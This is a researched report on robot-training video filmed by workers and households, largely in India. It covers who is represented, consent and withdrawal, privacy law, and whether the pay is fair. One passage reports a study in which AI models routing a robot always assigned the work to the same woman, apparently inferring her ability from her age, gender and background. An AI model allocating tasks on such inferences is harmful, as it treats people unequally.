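Workplaces account for 83% of the hours in HubEgo-100K, but nearly a third of those hours show trades carried out in homes, such as sewing at a home work table or plumbing in a client's house. Including the household footage, up to 44% of all hours may have been filmed in someone's home.

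### What gets left out

Pay affects who records the footage, so no company's contributors are a random sample of the population. The $15 to $20 that Objectways pays for an hour of recording in the United States buys several hours in Chennai, so a buyer who wants as many hours as possible will favour countries with low wages. Within each country, the people who accept are likely to have free time and few better-paid options.

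The equipment, however, can exclude poorer people. iPhones recorded 95.3% of the hours in HubEgo-100K, although most of the world's smartphones run Android. Amirian and colleagues don't explain why. Almost all the episodes also use an ultra-wide lens, which many cheap phones lack. The collection may therefore contain few poor households even if it includes poor countries. An employer that hands out cameras, as Zhang's factory does, removes this barrier.

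Rules on hand visibility can exclude people with disabilities. A contributor with one hand could not meet Hub Labs' minimum for frames showing both hands unless the software counted a prosthesis as a hand. Someone who had lost the use of an arm after a stroke would often fail to meet it too.

Rules about movement may also exclude some older or disabled people. EgoVerse's contributors have to avoid hesitation and corrections, which is harder for someone with a tremor or stiff joints. Ant Group's phone system discards clips in which a joint moves at an unusual speed. The number of people these rules exclude is unknown.

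Developers have a reason to prefer consistent demonstrations. Amirian and colleagues cite a robot study in which 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill led to less success than 200 from one experienced operator. But unusual movements can also be useful. A person who opens jars with one hand might provide the best available demonstrations for a robot with one arm.

#### Seventy hours of filters, four hours of beds

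Task quotas change which parts of life the footage shows. HubEgo-100K has 70 hours of servicing appliance filters and 4.1 hours of making beds. Bed-making, sweeping, taking out the rubbish and feeding pets add up to about 11 hours, compared with 1,227 hours on building sites. None of the 56 task types is home cooking. This mix makes sense for a collection of skilled work, and Amirian and colleagues warn that it doesn't reflect how often people do each task. A company that wanted to train a household robot would need to add other footage.

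To protect privacy, Hub Labs removes care tasks performed on another person, so a robot trained only on HubEgo-100K gets no examples of helping a patient wash, dress or eat. The release still includes 415 hours of salon, barber and nail services and 318 hours of pet grooming. The software that sorted the episodes by skill put only 0.1 hours, or about six minutes, under "Human Interaction & Handoffs".

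Removing care footage protects people at vulnerable moments, many of whom could not easily consent to being recorded. It also forces a company building a robot to help frail people at home to find its training data elsewhere, even if the largest collections keep growing.

Removing footage that shows children or other people's faces probably affects some households more than others. A mother who cooks in the room where her children play may lose most of her recording, while someone who lives alone loses nothing. Poorer families often live in fewer rooms, so the remaining footage may overrepresent richer households. Hub Labs could check this by publishing how much footage the privacy stage removes from each type of home.

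### Do robots work worse for some people?

Gaps in the footage do not necessarily make robots perform worse. HubEgo-100K lacks care work, but a robot might learn that work from another source, and a robot trained mostly in American kitchens might work well in Chennai. No published study appears to compare robots' success across countries or household incomes, between left-handed and right-handed users, or between disabled and non-disabled users. The closest evidence comes from software that analyzes images or video of people.

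In *What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?*, Plizzari, Perrett and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could recognise actions such as cutting in unfamiliar conditions. They used about 1.05 million clips from Ego4D, covering 60 actions, ten kinds of activity and 13 locations. In each of ten tests, the model had to recognise actions from one activity in one location, such as shopping in India, after training on footage that included neither that activity nor that location.

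The model performed poorly, but its accuracy rose when the researchers added footage that matched either the activity or the location, and rose further with footage that matched both. Matching the activity helped more in some tests, and matching the location helped more in others. For shopping in India, adding footage of shopping elsewhere didn't help, but footage of other activities in India did. For arts and crafts in Italy, footage of crafts elsewhere recovered 40% of the lost accuracy, while footage of other activities in Italy recovered none.

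This shows a gap in recognition, though not necessarily one between cultures. The locations include five US states, and each local team recruited its own participants and chose its own cameras. A model might do badly on the Indian clips partly because of how people there wore the camera. Recognising actions is also only part of a robot's task, since a robot that can recognise someone cutting a vegetable may still be unable to cut one.

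*ENACT* (2025) also found a gap in handedness when it tested vision-language models on first-person scenes of a robot handling objects. The models mistook left-hand actions for right-hand ones much more often than the reverse. They may have learned this bias from their training data, since most people are right-handed. A policy built on such a model could misread a left-handed person, but *ENACT* measured the models' answers, not a robot's success at a task.

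Developers could try to correct this by flipping videos from left to right, which makes a right-handed cook look left-handed. Flipping works less well for many tools, because a mirrored screw tightens in the wrong direction and mirrored right-handed scissors become left-handed scissors.

Robots can also treat people unequally without malfunctioning. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), three OpenAI models chose routes for a robot taking documents to human-resources staff. Over 100 runs, the models consistently sent it to the same woman. The researchers suggest that she seemed more capable because of her apparent experience, which the models may have inferred from her age, gender and cultural background. She would end up with all the work, but the test doesn't show that the robot was less able to serve anyone else.

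Tests in real homes have been too narrow or too small to answer the question. In ten New York homes, *OK-Robot* (2024) tested a robot that picks up objects and puts them elsewhere, then reproduced the system in Pittsburgh and in Fremont, California. All the homes are in the United States, and the researchers chose objects that the gripper could plausibly handle. For EgoVerse, Punamiya and colleagues repeated their experiments with different robots in several laboratories. This tests whether a result depends on one laboratory but provides little evidence about households.

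Figure's robot has worked in 30 unfamiliar homes, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, according to 钛媒体's *零样本干活！Figure 机器人走进 30 个陌生家庭，整理客厅、折毛巾、铺床*. Thirty homes are too few to compare groups of users. Suppose a robot tried one task once in each of 15 richer and 15 poorer homes, and succeeded in 80% of the richer homes and 60% of the poorer ones. The 95% margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 32 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

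Whose lives and work the footage shows will matter more if robots come to learn skilled hand movements mainly from people, a trend that the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes. The remaining robot data could correct for a hand or plate different from those in the footage, but only if its demonstrations include one.

Disabled people could be among the first to benefit from this research or to notice its gaps. *Watch, Learn, Assist* (2026) combines a vision model pretrained on first-person video with a camera on a prosthetic hand and readings of the hand's position to help control the hand. A person with one natural and one artificial hand may hold a jar or steady a plate differently from the people in most of the training footage. Testing whether this difference matters would take footage from prosthesis users, but a rule requiring both hands to be visible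 might exclude it.

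## Do the people recorded know what they are agreeing to?

Shoba Kirubakaran, the apron packer in Karur, was working at the Texworth textile factory when three men handed out GoPros and smart glasses. It was the third time she had to wear a camera. She learned that the footage was for training robots from an NPR reporter, whose story was broadcast in October 2026. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She has worked at the factory for ten years and says it is the only job she knows.

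A manager at a textile company in Karur that has worked with Objectways for nearly two years said in a video interview that all the employees had consented to the use of the data. One of them, Kanaki, knew that her recordings were for robotics. Kirubakaran's account may differ because it concerns another factory. It could also be the same factory, if the manager explained the project to only some workers, or if everyone signed a form that few of them read.

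Informed consent means that people agree to something after learning what it involves, and that they could have refused. Someone who records first-person video would need to know:

- what the footage is for, including whether it will train robots to do the contributor's own job
- which companies will receive it
- whether those companies may resell or publish it
- how long they will keep it
- what could go wrong, for example if a stranger recognises the contributor's home
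- that refusing, or stopping later, will not cost them their job or the pay they have already earned

None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. Nagraj, the Bengaluru grocer who wore a camera for Instawork, told Kava that the company wanted a robot to learn what people do. Kirubakaran's employer could have told her the same thing in one sentence.

### What the factory workers heard

Reporters for openDemocracy, a British news site, interviewed 20 workers at the two garment factories near Delhi that tried Egolab.AI's cameras. The workers had heard several explanations for the cameras, none of which mentioned robots. Human resources staff at one factory said clients would see how good the sewing was and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. A manager there told people the videos would train future workers. At the other factory, owned by Pearl Global, visiting executives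 said they wanted to know what people did during their shifts, workers told Scroll, an Indian news site.

That last explanation was partly true, since Egolab's free reports for factories did cover this. A sample report included scores for a "best worker" and a "worst worker". But the executives did not mention that the footage was also meant to be sold to robot developers.

Ankush Yadav, a young tailor, didn't believe what he heard, so he and his friends opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands, work and conversations. The manager who talked about training future workers said senior management had never explained the project, so even an honest supervisor could not have answered the workers' questions.

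Egolab told factories in its sales material that workers volunteer and can withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, aloud or in writing. Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, replied that the company had obtained consent to use the device "in our own way" but did not explain how. Even if he is right, workers who agree to wear a device have not necessarily agreed to the sale of the recordings.

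It was also hard to withdraw. Veena Devi took her camera off because it hurt her head, and her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. Others quietly removed theirs or kept putting them on and taking them off to spoil the footage. A manager said no worker wore the camera for the full eight hours.

A proper explanation would have mattered to at least some of these workers. Sonu Kumar, a tailor at Pearl Global, said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot. Instawork did tell Sushmitha, a tailor in Bengaluru, that a robot might one day do her work. She told Kava that this "doesn't feel okay", but she took the money.

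Instawork was more open than Egolab about the purpose, but it gave the market workers only a spoken explanation. The company says contributors can leave the programme and request deletion of their data, but none of the workers Kava interviewed had heard of this.

Other reports suggest that the problem extends beyond these factories. A Guardian investigation, as summarised by GoodElectronics, found that many Indian factory workers were not fully informed about how companies would use the recordings or that the recordings could be sold. Establishing who is responsible can be difficult. A video that spread widely in April 2026 shows at least ten garment workers in camera headgear, but the local factory owners contacted for Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* denied using such cameras. Scroll later identified the factory as Pearl Global's.

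These reports establish that some workers wore cameras without knowing why. They can't be used to estimate how many, because none of them is a survey and journalists are more likely to visit factories where people have complained.

### What the written terms say

Pronto, a Bengaluru company that sends cleaners to people's homes at short notice, has published some of the most detailed terms for this kind of recording. In May 2026 the press revealed that its workers wore outward-facing cameras while they washed dishes, folded laundry and cooked in customers' homes, according to *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI*, an article by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in. The company said this pilot reached only 0.1% of its customers and required their consent (Rai, Business Standard, 2026). It also said customers paid for the recorded service and had to opt in again before each booking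 (Business Today, 2026).

Pronto's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) date from July, two months after the controversy, so customers in the pilot may have agreed to different terms. Under the July version, customers confirm their consent with a one-time passcode and tick a box for each purpose, including AI training. The terms rule out "bundled consent" but require every box to be ticked, so it is unclear whether a household could accept recording for security and refuse AI training.

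A customer can withdraw at any time, and Pronto then deletes existing recordings within seven days unless there is a dispute or a legal reason to keep them. However, the company may keep anonymised data indefinitely and train AI models on it, including other companies' models. Footage of a household's kitchen may therefore stay in the training set, without the household's name, after the customer withdraws. An anonymised video of someone washing dishes is just as useful to a robot developer as the original.

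Pasi (2026) points out in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* that these protections are mainly for the customer. The cleaner wears the camera and supplies the skill, but the terms don't require her consent or give her a way to refuse. Pronto may cover this in a separate contract with its workers.

Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026) is much less specific. It took effect in January, before Figure began collecting footage through the app that became Index, and covers the company's services in general. Contributors may see additional terms in the app. The policy lists video of users and their surroundings among the data Figure collects, but gives the purpose as providing and improving its services and corresponding with users. It doesn't mention robot training, but Figure's launch announcement for Index does, so a contributor who read the announcement would at least know the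 purpose.

Under the policy, continued use of the services also counts as agreement to any changes. The policy describes rights to delete data, but these depend on which US state a person lives in. People in 108 countries had downloaded Index by its launch.

| What a contributor needs to know | Egolab near Delhi, according to workers | Instawork in Bengaluru | Figure's general policy | Pronto's customer terms |
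|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Quality checks, staff training or time study | Training robots | Providing and improving services | AI training, among others |
| Recipients | Not explained | Not in writing | Types of service provider | Types of third party |
| Resale | Not explained | Not in writing | A buyer of Figure could receive the data | Pronto may license anonymised insights |
| Duration | Not explained | Not in writing | As long as Figure's purposes require | Anonymised data may be kept indefinitely |
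| Risks | Not explained | Robots may do the same work | Imperfect data security | Camera may catch other people or documents |
| Refusal or withdrawal | Supervisors pressed workers to continue | Possible, but unknown to workers interviewed | Depends on location | Possible at any time |

Neither written document names a company that will receive the footage. Pronto may not know its future buyers when it records, but it could still promise to tell customers who the buyers are, or let customers exclude certain uses.

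#### Ethics review and control over recordings

Ethics committees reviewed much of the recording for university collections such as Ego4D. Companies often record without such review. Amirian and colleagues describe HubEgo-100K as commercially collected data rather than an institutional human-subjects study, so contributors had to rely on Hub Labs to explain the project fairly.

A committee's approval doesn't guarantee that everyone in the footage has agreed, as the University of Minnesota's rule on filming in public places shows. Software can give contributors more control than a form does. Ant Group's AoE system lets them pause recording, approve clips before upload, and withdraw. But reviewing a clip doesn't show them who will eventually buy it. Someone still has to explain that, and an outside committee could check whether the explanation is accurate.

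### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

A contributor can delete a clip before it leaves her phone. After that, the company has to identify which clips are hers before it can remove them. At Pearl Global, someone wrote down each camera's serial number beside the worker's factory ID, so it should have been possible to trace the recordings to each worker. If a company destroys such a list to protect workers' privacy, it can no longer find a worker's clips when she asks for their removal. To offer both anonymity and withdrawal, it would have to store the list separately and restrict who can see it.

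Clips are also hard to delete once they have been copied. A vendor can require its customers to delete a clip on request, but the request may have to pass through several subcontractors. After an open release, the vendor can't even require deletion. In December 2025 Build AI put Egocentric-100K on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download datasets. Build AI could remove the files from the site, but not from the computers of anyone who has already downloaded them. The workers near Delhi are not in that release, because they wore the cameras several months later.

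Deleting Kirubakaran's video would not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Her clips would have slightly changed a huge number of the model's internal values, which millions of other clips also changed. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without her clips. Researchers are working on methods that need less computing, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to verify that these have removed everything.

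Few companies would retrain a model for one person, because removing one contributor's hours from a large collection would probably not visibly change the robot's behavior. The privacy risk from the model may be small for the same reason. A policy that outputs joint movements is unlikely to reveal what someone's kitchen looks like, although a world-action model, which learns to predict video, could conceivably reproduce more of its training footage.

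Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users, which is a stronger reason to order deletion than a contributor changing her mind about terms she had understood.

A company can realistically promise to delete its own copy of a video, ask its customers to do the same and leave the video out of future training. A promise to undo everything that models have already learned from the video would be much harder to keep.

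### Other people in the picture

While Nagraj worked, his camera recorded customers handing money across the counter. His agreement with Instawork could not cover them. Figure invites Index contributors to film themselves serving guests at a café or stocking shelves in a shop, but doesn't explain in its launch announcement how to get permission from the guests or the shop's owner.

Workers can also be observed without wearing a camera. Egolab's sample report noted that workers from different stations had gathered near the person wearing camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m. One Pearl Global worker, who sometimes switched the device off, told Scroll that it was impossible to speak to a spouse without the device picking up the conversation.

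In private homes, Pronto leaves much of the responsibility to the customer. The customer agrees to tell relatives, visitors and domestic staff about the camera where practical, and to cover items such as identity papers, prescriptions and phone screens. If a visitor objects, the customer has to tell Pronto or the cleaner, and recording stops "to the extent reasonably feasible". A guest who arrives after recording has started may not know about the camera or that they can object.

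Pronto's rule for children is firmer. If children are in the area, the customer can ask for the recording to stop, and Pronto must comply at no extra charge. But an adult has to notice the children and ask. Hub Labs' automated cuts don't require a request, though they can miss a child who appears only between the frames the software checks.

#### What blurring leaves visible

Blurring faces mainly protects bystanders, because a head camera rarely shows its wearer's face. It does show her hands, with any rings, scars or tattoos, and it may record her voice. Someone who knows her could recognize her from these, and a company can't blur her hands without spoiling the footage for robot training.

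The movement of the picture can also identify her, even if her face never appears. In 2016 the computer scientists Yedid Hoshen and Shmuel Peleg showed that software could recognise people from a few seconds of video from head cameras they wore while walking. In their test it was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. The software would need other footage of the same person to compare, and footage of someone standing at a sink contains less of this movement.

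Homes are harder to disguise than faces. The view from a window might show where the home is, and the contents of a room can reveal a family's religion, health or income. Removing these details would also remove much of the variety that buyers of the video want from real homes.

Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. Yadav and his friends heard voices because they were playing the original recordings from the cameras, so this doesn't disprove Egolab's claim. But anyone else with access to the memory cards could have listened to the recordings too.

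### What the law requires

#### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in 2023, requires consent to be free, specific and informed. In November 2025, the government announced the rules for implementing the Act, but they take effect in stages over 18 months. Most of the privacy provisions, including those on consent, will not apply until mid-2027, according to openDemocracy. Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) is therefore misleading when it calls the announcement the Act's "full operationalisation". Egolab and Pronto both say they follow the Act, but in December 2026 nobody could yet enforce its consent rules against them.

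India's older privacy rules, from 2011, still require written consent for sensitive data. Their definition of biometrics includes "hand measurements", but only for authentication, such as unlocking a door, so the rules probably don't cover video used to train a robot to fold towels.

Even after the new consent rules take effect, Section 7(i) of the Act will allow employers to process personal data without consent for employment purposes or to protect themselves from loss. Pasi thinks this exemption could plausibly cover Egolab's productivity reports but not the sale of footage to AI companies. That seems right, since a factory can measure idle time without supplying footage to a robot developer.

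It is less clear whether the Act covers the footage at all. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, told Scroll that egocentric data falls outside the usual idea of personal data because it doesn't matter whose hand is making the cloth. Pasi thinks the Act probably covers the original recordings at Egolab because the company links them to individual workers. The serial numbers at Pearl Global support this view. But the Act may no longer apply once a company has anonymised the footage, and Pasi notes that the Act has no explicit test for when that happens.

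Kapoor argues more broadly that individual consent is the wrong way to address the risk to jobs. If Kumar refuses to wear a camera and a thousand other tailors agree, a robot can still learn to sew. Kapoor therefore proposes collective data rights, which would let workers decide together. A collective decision would still not settle some personal questions, such as whether Yadav minds a stranger hearing his conversations.

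#### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires informed consent, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A company has to tell them who will receive their data, at least by category, and either how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that.

European regulators are sceptical of consent given to an employer, because a worker may fear the consequences of saying no. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that consent is not a suitable legal basis for most data processing at work. If a factory in Poland handed out cameras the way Texworth did, a signed form might not be enough. The factory would have to show that workers could refuse without any disadvantage, or find another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in the recordings, which it would have to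 weigh against the workers' rights.

#### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law allows an employer to process workers' data without consent when necessary for managing staff under lawful workplace rules. Supplying videos of Zhang's sewing to a robot company hardly seems necessary for managing her. A company that passes personal data to another company must also tell the person the recipient's name and purpose, and get separate consent.

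Since nobody has told Zhang who uses her videos, her factory or its data supplier may have broken this rule, unless the footage was anonymous before it was passed on or she signed a form that named the recipient. If someone withdraws consent and deletion is technically difficult, a company may keep the data but must stop doing anything with it except storing and protecting it. This would prevent further training on a stored video, but it leaves unclear what should happen to a model already trained on it.

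#### Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of "hand or face geometry". A company needs a written release before it collects such a scan, and must state its purpose and how long it will keep the data. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so recklessly or intentionally. The Act also bans companies from selling biometric identifiers or otherwise profiting from them, even with consent. This ban could be a serious problem for a vendor that sells footage with tracked hands.

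The Act excludes ordinary photographs, so it probably doesn't cover a plain video of someone slicing mangoes. Software that measures 21 points on each hand produces something closer to a scan. Companies could reply that they use the points to copy movements, not to identify anyone. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it ruled in a case against Meta that the Act doesn't cover face data that can't identify a person. Whether hand-tracking data can identify someone may depend on how precisely it captures the proportions of the fingers.

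#### The inquiry into Pronto

India's IT ministry began looking into recordings of this kind in May 2026. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) says the inquiry concerns Human Archive, an American startup that puts camera headsets on Indian gig workers. But that summary is machine-written, and SFLC.in, Rai and Pasi all link the ministry's interest to Pronto. In late August, Pasi wrote that the ministry was still examining how Pronto collects its footage. The controversy has mostly been about the privacy of customers' homes, so a decision may not settle what a factory has to tell workers like Kirubakaran.

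## Can consent be free when people need the money?

Suppose Instawork had given Nagraj, the Bengaluru grocer, a contract that named the buyers, the purpose and the risks, and he had fully understood it. He might still have agreed only because he needed the money. Critics object to such deals for four reasons, which are easy to confuse because people often call all of them exploitation.

| Complaint | Gig worker who answers an advertisement | Employee whose supervisor tells her to wear a camera |
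|---|---|---|
| Coercion: someone threatens to make the contributor worse off if she refuses | Unlikely, since she can ignore the advertisement | Likely, if refusing could cost her the job |
| Undue inducement: the offer is so attractive that it distorts her judgement of the risks | Possible, if the pay is high and the risks are serious | Unlikely, if she gets little or nothing extra |
| Exploitation: both sides gain, but the other side takes an unfair share | Depends on the rate | Likely, if the factory keeps the money |
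| Background injustice: earlier wrongs left her with few good options | Possible | Possible |

Of the four, coercion most clearly makes consent unfree, and poverty alone doesn't amount to coercion. Objectways offered to pay Sriramyachandra for videos of her chores, and she would have been no worse off if she had ignored the offer. But a supervisor who tells a tailor to wear a camera or go home is threatening to take away a job she already has.

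Whether a factory is making an offer or threatening a penalty depends on what the worker could expect before anyone mentioned a camera. Kirubakaran had worked at Texworth for ten years, so firing her for refusing would have been a penalty. A factory that tells job applicants about the recording in advance is closer to making an offer, although the distinction would mean little to applicants if every factory in town did the same. Zhang's factory paid a bonus for wearing the camera, so a seamstress who declined would keep her normal wage.

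Workers can feel pressured even if no supervisor explicitly threatens them. There is no report that Texworth threatened Kirubakaran, but someone who knows only one job has good reason to worry about annoying her employer. A company can also threaten to withhold money it owes gig workers. If Instawork had told Nagraj to keep recording or lose the three days' pay he was still waiting for, that would have been coercion, but Kava doesn't report that this happened.

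### How much is the money worth?

Kirubakaran works from about 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., six days a week, for $90 a month, according to NPR. If she works all nine hours each day, she earns about $0.38 an hour over roughly 234 hours a month. Recording chores at home for $2.40 an hour, close to Sriramyachandra's rate, would pay about six times as much per hour, so she could match her monthly wage with 37.5 hours of accepted video.

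This comparison counts any lunch break as work. It assumes that the factory provides no benefits beyond her wage, orders never run out, the company accepts all her footage, and preparing and uploading it takes no time. If the company accepted only half her footage, she would still earn about three times her factory wage for each hour she recorded. Someone in Karur might therefore accept a privacy risk that a better-paid person would refuse.

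### Can a deal be unfair if both sides gain?

Astha Kapoor told NPR that making workers record themselves without an explanation is "exploitation of labor". The charge is harder to judge when the contributor knows what she is agreeing to and ends up better off.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that such a deal can still be exploitative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates this with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her life, but she is worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

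One way to define a fair price is to split the gains equally. Suppose Sriramyachandra would record for anything above 50 rupees an hour, and an hour of footage is worth 450 rupees to Objectways after its other costs. At 250 rupees, each side gains 200. But this rule gives the wrong answer in the desert example. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gains, so the rule implies that she is exploiting the seller.

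Wertheimer instead defined the fair price as what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. Home recording in India may come fairly close to this. Several companies are recruiting, and 250 rupees an hour is nearly three times what the tailors near Delhi earn.

Those tailors could not sell their recordings to anyone else. Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* reports that tailors at the Pearl Global factory were supposed to wear the cameras from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Over twelve working days, that schedule would produce 72 hours of footage per person. Even at $1.50 an hour, a tenth of the lowest price that Chinese vendors charge, the footage would be worth $108, whereas the workers got a carton of mango drink. Their actual footage was probably worth less because many took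 the cameras off, and Egolab would have had its own costs.

Critics of Wertheimer's account point out that a competitive wage can still be very low when many people need work. Richard notes in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders of low wages rely partly on Wertheimer's idea that exploitation occurs in defective markets. Wertheimer accepted that his fair price might not be just, all things considered.

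The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that a deal should leave people able to meet their basic needs. This is too much to ask of someone who buys a single video. It is more reasonable to ask this of a factory that employs people full time, or perhaps of Micro1, which expects at least ten hours of video a week, according to Yang.

Economists have also defined exploitation as paying workers less than their work adds to output. This definition gives odd results for training data, because a later hour of video added only about a hundredth as much to Dyna-2's score as an early hour. If pay matched what each hour added, two people who folded the same towels equally well could earn very different amounts, depending on who recorded first.

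#### Is a bad offer worse than no offer?

A company could reply that it has no duty to recruit in Chennai. This reply relies on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, that a deal both sides accept and gain from can't be morally worse than no deal, as long as the company is free to stay away and the deal harms nobody else. Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt this claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It would mean, for example, that nobody could blame a trader for selling overpriced generators after a disaster, because nobody blames traders who stay at home.

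Even if the principle is right, it may not apply to first-person video, because the camera can record a contributor's children or customers, and the footage may help build a robot that replaces people who never consented. The principle is an even weaker defence for a factory that pays its workers nothing extra for wearing a camera.

#### When the injustice came earlier

Another complaint is that Indian contributors accept low rates because of injustices the camera companies didn't cause. New Left Review reports that the minimum wage in the industrial region around Delhi has been frozen since 2016, and that contract labour and fragmented supply chains make it nearly impossible to form a union there. A tailor in the region might accept a poor offer because earlier policies held down her wages.

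The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation always depends on an earlier injustice of this kind, which lets one side gain more and leaves the other with less. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski disagrees. If an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to rebuild it, the builder profits from the crime but doesn't exploit the owner. By the same reasoning, Objectways could pay a fair rate even in a town where wages are unjustly low.

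Banning the work would not raise the low wages, and it would take away Sriramyachandra's 250 rupees an hour. A better response to background injustice is to improve people's other options, through higher factory wages or a social safety net, so that they can afford to turn down a bad recording job.

### Can an offer be too good?

In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued that complaints about undue inducement in medical research are almost always mistaken. He and his colleagues later developed the argument in the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, they define an inducement as undue only if a very attractive offer undermines someone's judgement and leads them to accept a serious risk to their fundamental interests. By this definition, good pay can't be an undue inducement to join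 a properly reviewed study, because such a study doesn't expose people to those risks.

Stuart Rennie, who wrote that summary, points out the awkward implication that researchers could offer "whopping big sums of cash" for a low-risk study and do nothing wrong.

Emanuel's argument works only if someone has checked the risks. Companies can hand out head straps without checking them, and footage of a home may reveal where it is and what is worth stealing. His argument is therefore a reason for companies to have the risks checked and reduced before they recruit people, but not a reason to keep pay low.

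Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, agree that money doesn't seem to blind people to risk. They worry that someone may find a large payment impossible to refuse even though she strongly prefers not to take part, perhaps because she distrusts the researchers. She would then be acting against her own will even if the study were perfectly safe. They suggest looking for unusually high rates of regret or dropout, and limiting incentives to 100 euros until there is better evidence.

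Al and colleagues accept that people can work for money voluntarily even when they would rather do something else. Sushmitha, the Bengaluru tailor who felt uneasy about training a robot but took the money, may therefore still have consented freely. In their view, that depends on whether she would later feel that the decision was not really her own. Recording companies could investigate this by asking former contributors whether they regret taking part.

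#### The dilemma over higher pay

It seems that no rate could satisfy both the critics who worry about exploiting people and those who worry about tempting them. A higher rate makes the offer harder to refuse, and a lower one lets the company keep more of the profit.

Al and colleagues avoid this dilemma by distinguishing three kinds of payment. Reimbursement covers expenses, compensation pays for time and inconvenience, and an incentive is anything extra that persuades people to join. They would limit only incentives, and they say the exploitation argument concerns compensation. Sriramyachandra's hourly rate is mostly compensation, so a limit on incentives wouldn't affect it. A bonus of 10,000 rupees just for signing up would be an incentive.

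They also argue that joining a medical trial differs from taking a job, because participants usually need no skill and let other people use their bodies. Recording housework or sewing is much more like a job. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch also compare research with work in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer*, and they point out that outside research, people usually object when someone fails to pay for a service.

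### What happened when researchers varied the payment

In a study published in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested the effect of payment in two real medical trials. One trial compared ways to help people stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. They randomly chose how much to offer each patient for joining.

| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
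|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking, 654 patients | 21.8% agreed | $200: 35.9% agreed | $500: 47.1% agreed |
| Walking in hospital, 642 patients | 45.4% agreed | $100: 48.1% agreed | $300: 43.0% agreed |

The larger payment more than doubled the share of people who joined the smoking trial, while payment made no clear difference in the walking trial. People may reasonably do something for $500 that they wouldn't do for nothing, so a higher share doesn't prove undue inducement.

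To test whether money distorted judgement, the researchers asked patients to rate the risk on a ten-point scale. If payment made people ignore risk, it should have affected most those who thought the study was dangerous. They measured this with an interaction odds ratio. A value of 1 means payment affects people equally whatever risk they see, and a higher value means it has more effect on those who see more risk.

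The researchers decided in advance to rule out undue inducement if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 2.0, according to Physician's Weekly. The upper end was 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial. A similar test showed no sign that payment mainly attracted poorer patients. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how long people spent reading about the risks, how well they understood the study or how coerced they felt.

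Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payments were associated with a smaller enrolment gap between Black and White patients. Good pay might likewise bring a wider range of households into a video collection.

*An Offer You Can't Refuse* (2017) provides some evidence that payment can harm people's judgement. In two experiments, incentives biased how people searched for information before making a decision. But the paper also shows that rational people could search this way, so the bias doesn't prove that the money harmed their judgement.

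#### Is filming at home like joining a trial?

Halpern told The Hospitalist that the findings should end concerns about "moderate incentives in low-risk trials". Filming a home may also be low-risk, but its risks are harder to describe in advance. A contributor can't know what information software will be able to extract from her videos in ten years, or who will have copies by then. Her family and visitors also bear some of the risk, though they weren't part of the decision.

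The amounts are also hard to compare, because $500 would be more than five months' wages for Kirubakaran. The patients received a single offer, whereas a contributor may come to rely on the recording income for rent or school fees. She might accept the first job freely but find it much harder to refuse a later one in which the company wants to film her bedroom.

The trials are reasonable evidence that good pay doesn't automatically make people careless. But the patients weren't deciding whether to obey an employer, so the results aren't evidence that factory workers consent freely.

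### Are contributors training their replacements?

Ponni makes flower garlands by the roadside in Bengaluru and has been paid to wear a phone on her forehead. In *India's workers are training AI robots to take their jobs*, she worries that the next generation of people doing this kind of work "will face a problem". In *Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Bhattacharya (2026) quotes Ravi Kumar, a factory worker who expects the recordings to lead to job losses.

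Objectways' chief executive is more optimistic. He told AFP that some jobs are "supposed to be taken over" so that people can do better things (Hürriyet Daily News). Manish Agarwal, whose company Humyn Labs also sells recordings, told AFP that humans and robots will work together one day (Dawn).

Kapoor doubts that robots will replace many Indian workers soon, because robots cost a lot to buy and run, and electricity in parts of India is expensive and unreliable. Objectways' chief executive agrees about the cost, and his own buildings in Karur depend on large generators. But Indian workers could lose their jobs even if robots never become cheap in India. A clothing brand could move its orders from Karur to a robotic factory in a richer country with reliable power.

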